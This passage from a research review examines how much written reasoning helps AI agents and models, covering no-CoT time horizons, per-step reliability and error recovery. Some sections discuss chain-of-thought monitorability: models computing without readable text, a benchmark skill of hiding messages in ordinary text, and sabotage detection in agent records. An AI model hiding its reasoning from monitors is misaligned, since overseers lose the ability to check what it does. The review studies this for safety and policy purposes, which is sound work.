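| SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.7% → 49.3% | 23,841 → 54,463 | 56.2 → 58.5 |
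| SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus | 52.0% → 48.7% | 36,519 → 65,634 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.6% → 50.6% | 48,202 → 68,003 | 40.2 → 33.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.3% → 46.1% | 25,158 → 40,642 | 25.5 → 22.1 |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. In the third row, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced some of its acting with thinking. It wrote 41% more text and took 17% fewer turns, but solved the same share of tasks.

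Sun and colleagues' method, Second Thought, adds reasoning while the agent waits for a tool to finish. Four parallel copies of the model check assumptions, recall earlier constraints, rehearse next steps and suggest alternatives. The agents took fewer turns in all nine combinations of model and test. Success rose significantly in two, by 12.4 and 10.2 points, both on Terminal-Bench. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the gain was larger than the one from forced reasoning, so the content of the extra thought may matter more than its length.

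Tests of customer-service agents also had mixed results. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) required a written thought before every step, which helped GPT-4.1 on airline cases but lowered its score on retail cases from 63.5% to 52.5%. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) found that Phi-4-reasoning wrote much more than Qwen3.5-4B and scored higher on MATH-500, 92.4% to 87.6%. Both models scored about 12% on GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools. This comparison is weak evidence because Phi-4-reasoning reached its 4,096-token limit on all but one of the 165 GAIA tasks.

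### Deciding what to do next

On very long tasks, the returns from further action also eventually shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the best solution so far improved as agents used more tokens. Once a run outgrows the model's context, the software has to compress its history. After the first few compressions, agents gained no more from continuing than from starting fresh several times and keeping the best result. In programming contests with the same judge, expert humans made better use of extra time than the agents did.

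*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, suggests that agents need to deliberate about which work is worth doing. Its system separates a controller from the workers that do the task. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends instructions and selected earlier results to the workers. In the comparison system, the same model directs the same workers but is given the whole history and chooses each action in a single call.

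The table gives scores in percent with direct control, followed by scores with the separate controller.

| Model | IMO ProofBench-Advanced | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

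The first three tests cover proofs, visual puzzles and long chains of reasoning, and their workers had no outside tools. Only ProgramBench is agent work in the usual sense. Its workers must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read, so they can always try an input and see the correct output. Even with this feedback, the controller raised the average score by 3.8 points, about as much as on the other tests.

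The separate controller's gain depended on a large budget. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control scored about 64% with a limit of either 400 or 1,200 model calls, and it used only 18% of the larger limit. The separate controller rose from 64.1% to 71.5%. With Opus 4.8, the controller scored lower than direct control at 400 calls, 56.6% to 62.7%, and overtook it only with more calls. Part of the controller's advantage therefore comes from doing more work, although Opus 4.8 under direct control also doubled its calls and gained less than three points. Dahal and colleagues changed the summary, the stages and the access to memory together, so their results do not show which change mattered.

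### Reasoning between tool calls

Many current agents use interleaved reasoning, in which the model reasons after each tool result and keeps its earlier reasoning in the context. MacStories' *On MiniMax M2 and LLMs with Interleaved Thinking Steps* credits Anthropic with pioneering it in Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) contrasts it with two alternatives. In the first, the model does all its reasoning before the first action, so it cannot adapt to what it finds. In the second, the model reasons at every turn but the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model has to work out its plan again each time.

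MiniMax (2025), the Chinese company that makes M2, reported what happened when it kept the earlier reasoning instead of deleting it.

| Test | Deleted | Kept | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.2% | 69.4% | 1.1 |
| xBench | 66.0% | 72.0% | 1.3 |
| GAIA | 67.9% | 75.7% | 1.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.4% | 44.0% | 1.7 |
| tau2-bench | 64% | 87% | 3.8 |

Earlier reasoning may matter most when nothing else records it, which would explain the pattern. The edited files and test output in a software repair show how far the agent has got, while in a customer conversation its plan may exist only in its reasoning. But MiniMax had trained M2 on examples that interleave reasoning with actions, so part of the loss could come from an unfamiliar format.

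Other developers found smaller benefits. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports gains of about 2 to 5% for reasoning models on multi-turn tool calls. *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks, including 3.2% on MATH-500.

Agents may need only a short summary of their earlier reasoning. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick*, had a language model rewrite each piece of reasoning as a short note while four agents worked on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The notes were 43 to 79% shorter, and the number of solved tasks rose or fell by at most three. With 50 tasks and one run per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest loss in performance.

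### What a small gain can hide

Reasoning per step is a poor measure of an agent's serial computation, because an agent can reason less at each step but take more steps. In Hristov's experiment, Kimi K2.6 with shortened notes from another model wrote 31% less reasoning per response but gave 25% more responses, and it solved 32 tasks instead of 31. Other agents made fewer tool calls, so shorter reasoning does not always lead to more steps.

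In Sun and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its normal setting wrote an average of about 420 tokens per turn on SWE-Bench Pro. That is a short chain of thought compared with those in contest mathematics, but over a whole task it adds up to nearly 24,000 sequential passes through the network, plus the computation done by the tools. Doubling the reasoning extends a process that is already long, so a small gain from doubling does not show that a short process would be enough.

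The same problem affects experiments that switch reasoning off, because the agent can still act and read the results. With reasoning on rather than off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's odds of success are 43 times as high on contest mathematics and 1.5 times as high on SWE-bench Verified. These ratios measure how much written reasoning adds to the other serial steps the model can still take, and it can take many more of those steps in the software test.

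To measure how much serial computation agent work needs, a study would have to limit reasoning and turns separately and together. If success fell sharply only when both were scarce, each must have been making up for a shortage of the other. The cybersecurity test of alias3-max and Mistral Large 4 limited both, but its guided steps left the models too little planning to do for the results to settle the question.

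## How much can models do without writing any reasoning?

Without writing any reasoning, the best models in early 2026 could answer about half of the questions that take a person around three minutes. Later that year, they could answer about half of the questions that take a person several times as long. These tests are stricter than switching off an agent's reasoning, because the model has to answer immediately and almost all of its computation must fit into a single pass through its layers.

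Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) measured what 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), can do without writing any reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They measured it as the no-CoT time horizon, which is METR's 50% time horizon for a model that may not write a chain of thought.

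### Measuring immediate answers

Ward and colleagues used 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding a message in ordinary text. For each benchmark, they wrote prompts that ruled out reasoning, and they restricted the output format so that nothing could come before the answer. They based their main trend on benchmarks with very short answers, often a single token.

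The researchers defined a question's length as the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks included human times, and the researchers ran small trials with people for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, using questions with known times as examples. As a check that does not depend on human times, the researchers ran o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, eight times on each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt. They dropped questions it never solved.

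GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon when answering immediately, at about 3 minutes of human time or 1,500 tokens of o3-mini's reasoning. Since 2019, the time horizon had doubled every 373 days and the token horizon every 437 days. In separate domains, the time horizon's doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days. Ward and colleagues compare this with METR's agentic software tasks, on which models can reason in writing and the estimated doubling time is shorter, at 182 days.

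However, the 95% confidence interval for the 373-day doubling time is wide, running from 167 to 691 days. It includes 182 days, so the human-time data alone cannot rule out that the two horizons grew equally fast. The token horizon has a narrower interval, 341 to 571 days, but only because the calculation treats o3-mini's token counts as exact.

Ward and colleagues regard their horizons as lower bounds, because reasoning models may be unused to giving forced short answers and better prompts might improve their performance. But some of the benchmarks test recall of facts, so part of the growth in these horizons could come from models knowing more.

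### Greenblatt's mathematics problems

The study extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its co-authors. Greenblatt first tried past AIME questions, but Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of them correctly without reasoning and did as well on hard ones as on easy ones, which suggests it had memorized answers. Greenblatt then collected about 900 less familiar problems, mostly from a US middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. Accuracy on these fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

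Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the new problems when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The odds ratio is about 12, even though most of the problems are much easier than those on the AIME.

Greenblatt also tested whether extra text without reasoning helps. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much. The filler makes the computation wider but no deeper, and the model cannot store a readable intermediate result in it, so the six-point gain comes from wider computation. Written reasoning added 46 points on the same problems, so most of its benefit must come from what the model writes.

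### Did most gains since GPT-4 come from written reasoning?

The no-CoT trend and METR's trend diverged after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Ward and colleagues infer that most gains in capability since then have come from written-out reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single pass.

A rough calculation shows how much that inference could explain. Suppose both horizons measured the same ability, once with written reasoning and once without. Progress without reasoning would then account for 182/373 of the doublings, and written reasoning for the rest:

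$$1 - \frac{182}{373} \approx 0.51$$

METR's figure for models released since 2023 is 131 days. Using that instead gives

$$1 - \frac{131}{373} \approx 0.65$$

Under this assumption, "most" would mean between half and two thirds.

But the horizons measure different abilities. METR's agents write code, run it and read the results over many turns, while the main no-CoT trend comes from questions with short answers. If developers only taught a model to use a debugger better, METR's horizon would grow and the no-CoT horizon would not, so subtracting one from the other would wrongly count the gain as an effect of written reasoning. The 51 to 65% therefore includes gains from better tool use and training on software tasks as well as from written reasoning.

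A fair test would use the same tasks with and without reasoning. Greenblatt's problems allow that comparison, but only for mathematics. For agents, the closest evidence comes from Ward and colleagues, who added longer answers and multi-turn agent tasks to one version of the trend. The doubling time changed little, but the newest models had longer estimated horizons because they did very well on the agent tasks while writing only tool calls. Either these tasks need little written reasoning, or the models did the reasoning elsewhere.

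### Why agents are hard to test without reasoning

A model has no room for intermediate steps in a single-token answer, but it can write them inside a program. For example, an agent fixing the timeout bug described earlier could write a code comment noting that the value is text when it comes from the environment and a number when it comes from the settings file. That comment is a reasoning step the agent can read before writing the next line.

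The instructions for one command-line test in the no-CoT study prohibited several ways of writing out reasoning: text before or after a tool call, comments in the code, and planning inside print statements or text variables. A model could still write functions that never run, or use long variable names to record its conclusions. It could also disobey the instructions, which it couldn't do if the format accepted only one token.

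Even an agent that followed every instruction could save a partial result to a file and read it back, or have Python do a calculation. An experimenter could prohibit these actions too, but the agent also uses them to do its job. Kimi-K3 made a similar substitution by writing far more visible text when its reasoning was turned off. A high score on an agent test without a chain of thought therefore shows that the agent can manage without a separate space for reasoning, but not that it can manage without intermediate steps.

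### The jump in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, exceeded the trend of about one doubling a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), appeared in December. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra solved problems that take strong contest students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. The increase is 2.7 doublings, which would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate.

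*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), by the same team as the no-CoT study, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The team had earlier predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028.

Its estimate for Astra depends heavily on one assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and too few hard questions remained to show where its success rate falls to half. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer tests gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave 9 minutes instead. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some two-hour tasks, and was willing to say only that the horizon was probably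 above 8 minutes.

Scores on individual benchmarks don't have this problem. The table compares the two models' scores when they write no reasoning, using figures from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's contest mathematics | 39% | 77% | 5.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% | 4.6 |
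| Codeforces (contest programming) | 54% | 79% | 3.2 |
| Predicting test cases for code | 54% | 98% | 42 |
| Turning a description into a shell command | 77% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 6.9 |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.3 |

Astra improved on both mathematics and code, but unevenly. In the Codeforces test, the model writes a whole program, so it could work through some steps in the code. Predicting test cases requires only a short answer, so the jump there is better evidence of computation inside the network. In a test with chains of up to ten lookups, where each result is needed to find the next, Astra answered every question, while GPT-5.5 answered 63%.

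Meaningless text helped Astra more than it had helped Opus 4.5. Counting to 500 before answering raised Astra's score on Greenblatt's problems by 12 points, to almost 90%.

Human minutes are a poor common scale for these results. Astra's horizon was 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A likely reason is that a person has to read a long record line by line, while a network processes all of it in parallel. Even a small KenKen requires deductions that depend on one another, and those are hard to fit into one pass through the network. An average horizon of three or 20 minutes combines both kinds of question, so it does not mean that a model can answer any question that takes a person that long.

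### The role of pretraining

Models have become better at unwritten reasoning partly because they have become better at predicting text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that no-CoT ability improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

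$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with greater no-CoT ability.

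Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also help, which may be relevant to Astra. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which the model passes its internal calculations through some of the same layers more than once before writing a token. Each token then gets more serial computation than the number of layers suggests. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. It is therefore unclear how much of Astra's jump comes from the design and how much from better pretraining.

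Perplexity offers another way to check the inference about gains since GPT-4. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. This share is close to the 51% above, but it divides progress differently because it includes everything developers did after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The result may not apply to closed models.

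The two sources of progress also depend on each other. Every token in a chain of thought comes from a pass through the same network, so a network that can do more in one pass needs fewer written steps and makes fewer mistakes in each. Better pretraining would therefore raise the scores models get when they reason, even if developers never changed how models reason. As a result, no single percentage can fully separate the contribution of written reasoning from that of what the network can do in one pass.

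### Limiting text and limiting the network

A developer who wanted a model to deliberate less could prohibit written reasoning or limit the computation inside the network. The effects can be compared with a simple count of serial steps:

$$D \approx K\,(r + a)\,d$$

Here K is the number of turns, r and a are the tokens of reasoning and of action or answer per turn, and d is the depth of one pass. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns, with 300 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens of commands in each. Without reasoning, its passes through the network fall from 20,000 to 5,000. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before giving a three-digit answer would be left with only a few passes. Halving d instead would halve the total in both cases. The count overstates how much deliberation the agent keeps, because a command token carries less deliberation than a reasoning token might but counts the same.

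A ban on written reasoning would therefore reduce performance more in mathematics than on agent tasks, as long as agents could still act freely. It would limit models less as they improve. GPT-5.5 would have been limited to questions that take people about three minutes, while Astra can probably answer questions several times as long without writing any reasoning. The ban would also remove the part of the computation that people can read.

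Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives companies a way to calculate the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined. A cap on this depth would not limit written reasoning, so models could still solve AIME problems by writing out the steps. Setting the cap at the depth of today's ordinary transformers would require no changes from their developers at first, but it would rule out designs that loop through the layers many times. Models might still get better at solving problems without written reasoning, because better pretraining can help a network do more with the same depth.

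OpenAI has proposed capping perplexity to pace AI development. A cap would limit the main known source of unwritten reasoning, but it would also leave models less capable than they could have been at every written step and action. If Ivanov's estimate for open models holds more widely, a cap would at most halve the speed of AI progress, and the rest would come from post-training and longer reasoning.

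## Why might small gains per step matter more on long tasks?

A long task gives a model many chances to fail, so a small improvement in each step can let it finish much longer tasks. The software tests that showed modest gains from reasoning consist mostly of short jobs, so they could understate how much reasoning helps with longer ones.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps that the model completes half the time:

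$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task of that length. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which a test with 100 questions could easily miss. On a 100-step task, success would rise from 37% to 90%. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

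### A test of pure execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and then tests how real models depart from it. The task measures only execution, because the model is given the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model is told which word or words to use, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

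In the first experiment, seven open models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning. Most almost always got the first turn right. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when the experimenters tested each skill separately, so the hard part was keeping the total correct while doing both.

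Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant p. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so earlier mistakes make another mistake more likely. Very large models were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they got worse when the history contained errors.

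Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem and stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning, so they may have solved each turn from scratch.

The second experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

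| Model | Reasoning | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | fewer than 4 |
| Kimi K2 | No | no more than 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | more than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

V3 and R1 differed by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, yet R1 could execute at least 25 times as many steps here. Much of that difference comes from R1 being able to write out its working, since models without reasoning training also improved significantly when prompted to think step by step. In ordinary computer work, an agent with a command line could also add the numbers with a short program. The step counts are therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning lengthens the computer tasks a model can complete.

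Self-conditioning seems to occur in more realistic work too. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' records of failed agents and estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a simulated household test resembled self-conditioning. They judged these cases by hand, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

Later test results are more mixed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. At each step the model counted the records so far, added two numbers and flagged any record it had already seen. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate on repeated records rose about sixfold after step 200. A single p therefore hides large differences between the parts of a step. When Serval changed the count once to a wrong number, the model continued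 from that number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the correct count before each message corrected all 20 runs within two steps.

Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. The score fell much less when Astra worked in the Codex harness. But longer runs don't always make each step less reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a disk-moving puzzle among many agents, and the error rate per step hardly changed as the puzzle grew.

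### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The same formula can describe METR's time horizons if minutes of human work take the place of steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning an equal chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope:

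$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord's curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also has a simple explanation, since a long task may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed. The curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the published version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of models' 50% horizons. Human results differ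 even more from the curve. People completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so Ord's curve predicts that they would complete less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

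A k of 1 gives the half-life model, and a k below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The value of k matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could do 10-minute tasks with 99% reliability if k were 1, but only 37-second tasks if k were 0.6. Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits slightly better than this one and the two give very different results for very short tasks.

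A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling risk curve, so such a curve does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and agents have a half-life of four hours on the easy ones and 15 minutes on the hard ones. They would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the one-hour result would predict only 20% at two hours, so the risk seems to fall even though it is constant within each task.

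Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to separate these explanations, and found no model whose risk of failure clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the risk appeared to rise. In the January 2026 data, this rise disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. The apparent rise also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and it may occur because the difficulty of a task grows faster than the time people need for it.

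The essay *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, which does not assume a risk of failure per minute. It proposes that a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard subtask, and that the agent fails if it cannot do the hardest one. Under this model, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one-hour tasks would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under Ord's original rule. The two rules fit METR's data about equally well. Deliberation that made every routine step slightly more reliable would hardly help an agent that fails on one hard step, though the essay acknowledges that real agents fail on easy subtasks too.

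### When agents repair their mistakes

All these formulas are too strict if agents can repair their errors. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, mostly from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it.

Let c be the share of errors that the agent repairs or that do no harm. Only the remaining errors end the task, so the horizon becomes

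$$H_{0.5} \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers has a horizon of 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, its horizon is 693 steps, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Repairs add steps, but only a few if errors are rare. Successful recoveries on Terminal-Bench took a median of five steps.

How often agents recover from errors depends heavily on the feedback they get. In *LH-Bench* (2026), agents turning designs into working code corrected 70% of 590 errors. They corrected more than 85% when output from a compiler or similar tool showed what was wrong, but only 17% when the error showed up as an ambiguous configuration problem. If an agent made errors on 1% of its steps, correcting 85% of them would give a horizon of about 460 steps, while correcting 17% would give about 83.

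Agents also have to act on the feedback. On Terminal-Bench, successful and failed runs contained visible signs of error about equally often. The agent responded to at least one of these signs before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Some errors are easier to notice and to fix, so responding may not explain the whole gap between successful and failed runs. In one failed run, a command to enter a project folder did nothing. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until 21 steps later.

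Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found the same neglect in teams of agents. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

Deleting mistakes from an agent's history, as self-conditioning might suggest, helped in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, but it can backfire when a mistake has changed something outside the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered the new model's accuracy on the remaining items from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised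 accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

### How much this adds to the case for deliberation

Reasoning could lengthen an agent's horizon either by preventing errors or by helping the agent notice them. The second seems plausible because, on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K3 used more of its extra reasoning to check results than for any other kind of work. If better checking raised the share of repaired errors from 80% to 90%, half as many errors would go unrepaired and the horizon would double.

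A moderate gain on each task can become more valuable when several tasks must all succeed, because the gains compound. Kimi-K3 solved 73% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without its reasoning and 89% with it. If a customer needed all ten of a set of such fixes to work, Kimi-K3 would succeed about 4% of the time without reasoning and 31% with it, assuming independent failures. The odds ratio would grow from 3 for one fix to 10 for all ten.

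But the same arithmetic applies to mathematics. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete about 1.4 times as many bug fixes in a row, and 23 times as many HMMT problems, before its chance of a perfect record fell to half. Its odds of success on SWE-bench Verified rose by only half, which also rules out a tenfold gain in reliability per step. A gain of that size, such as from 99% to 99.9%, would multiply the odds by ten even on a task with a single step.

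So far there is little sign that reasoning helps more on longer tasks, as it should if compounding were the main effect. V4-Pro's odds ratio was 1.5 on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but only 1.2 on Toolathlon's long tasks. This is weak evidence, because the tests differ in more than length. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested choices that arise partway through long projects. Models chose worse when the consequences lay further ahead, and more reasoning made little difference. Moving from the lowest to the highest effort changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The information needed to choose well often appeared only in later work, so thinking longer before choosing could not provide it.

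Compounding is a good reason not to dismiss a gain of a few points on short software tests, but it is not evidence that deliberation matters as much for long computer work as for mathematics. Running one model with and without reasoning on the same kind of task at several lengths would show whether the benefit grows with length.

### Do mathematical proofs work the same way?

One false step makes a finished proof invalid, so proofs fit the simple formula better than most agent work does. Small gains per step therefore compound in long derivations too, which may already explain some of the large gain from reasoning on contest mathematics.

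A wrong line in a draft proof changes nothing outside the draft, so the solver can simply cross it out, whereas an agent may have to restore deleted records. But a solver without a proof checker has to find the wrong line unaided. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they correct it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which this kind of self-correction is especially unlikely to catch.

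Many attempts at a proof fail because the solver never has the necessary idea, which is more like failing the hardest subtask than slipping on one of many easy steps. Repeated attempts help, since a solver that finds the idea one time in ten has a 65% chance of finding it at least once in ten independent attempts. Sinha and colleagues note that in mathematics, taking the most common answer from many short attempts can compete with longer reasoning. On their addition task, this method helped only slightly, even when the attempts together used as many tokens as a written chain of thought.

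## Is the difference due to the tasks or to what was trained?

The difference is due to both the tasks and the training. Developers have greatly raised bug-fixing scores by training agents on software work, even when the agents write little reasoning. So the first reasoning models improved only a little on software mostly because of what their developers had trained them on. But long written reasoning adds far more to contest mathematics than to bug fixing, even in a model trained for both.

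"Reasoning" covers both reinforcement learning, a training method, and the long text a model writes when someone uses it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gained both at once, so their launch scores don't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains, but the estimate did not cover agent work.

### Four explanations

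There are at least four possible reasons why mathematics gained first and most.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics needs more serial steps | Long reasoning helps mathematics more, even in a model trained well for both | A model that writes little does as well on hard mathematics as one that writes a lot |
| Mathematical answers are easier to check | Software scores jump once training has fast, reliable tests | Training with good tests still brings little improvement |
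| Developers had more mathematics problems than realistic software environments | Software scores rise as developers build more environments | Many more environments make no difference |
| Other obstacles hold software agents back, such as finding the right files, long contexts, tools and unstated requirements | Practice with tools raises scores without longer reasoning | A model with the right files and familiar tools does no better |

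All four explanations could be true together. Developers can write better tests, build more environments and give a model more practice with tools, but they cannot change how many dependent steps a problem contains. A gap caused by dependent steps should therefore remain after better training, while a gap with any of the other causes should shrink.

The most useful test is a model that learned to act as an agent through reinforcement learning but writes little or no reasoning.

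### Agents trained to act

Moonshot AI released such a model, Kimi K2, in July 2025. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the company first generated tens of thousands of examples of tool use, drawing on more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 invented ones. It then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, logic, programming contests and real GitHub issues, using a system that could run over 10,000 sandboxed computers at once. The training penalized answers that exceeded a token limit set for each kind of task. The Kimi Team explained that longer answers help with complex reasoning but often don't justify the extra computation on other tasks.

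K2 has no extended thinking mode, and it solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. The closest comparison is DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated V3 that also lacks a long-reasoning mode. Both models have the same number of layers and use a similar number of parameters for each token. The table compares this pair with two pairs in which the second model reasons at length. Odds ratios are in parentheses.

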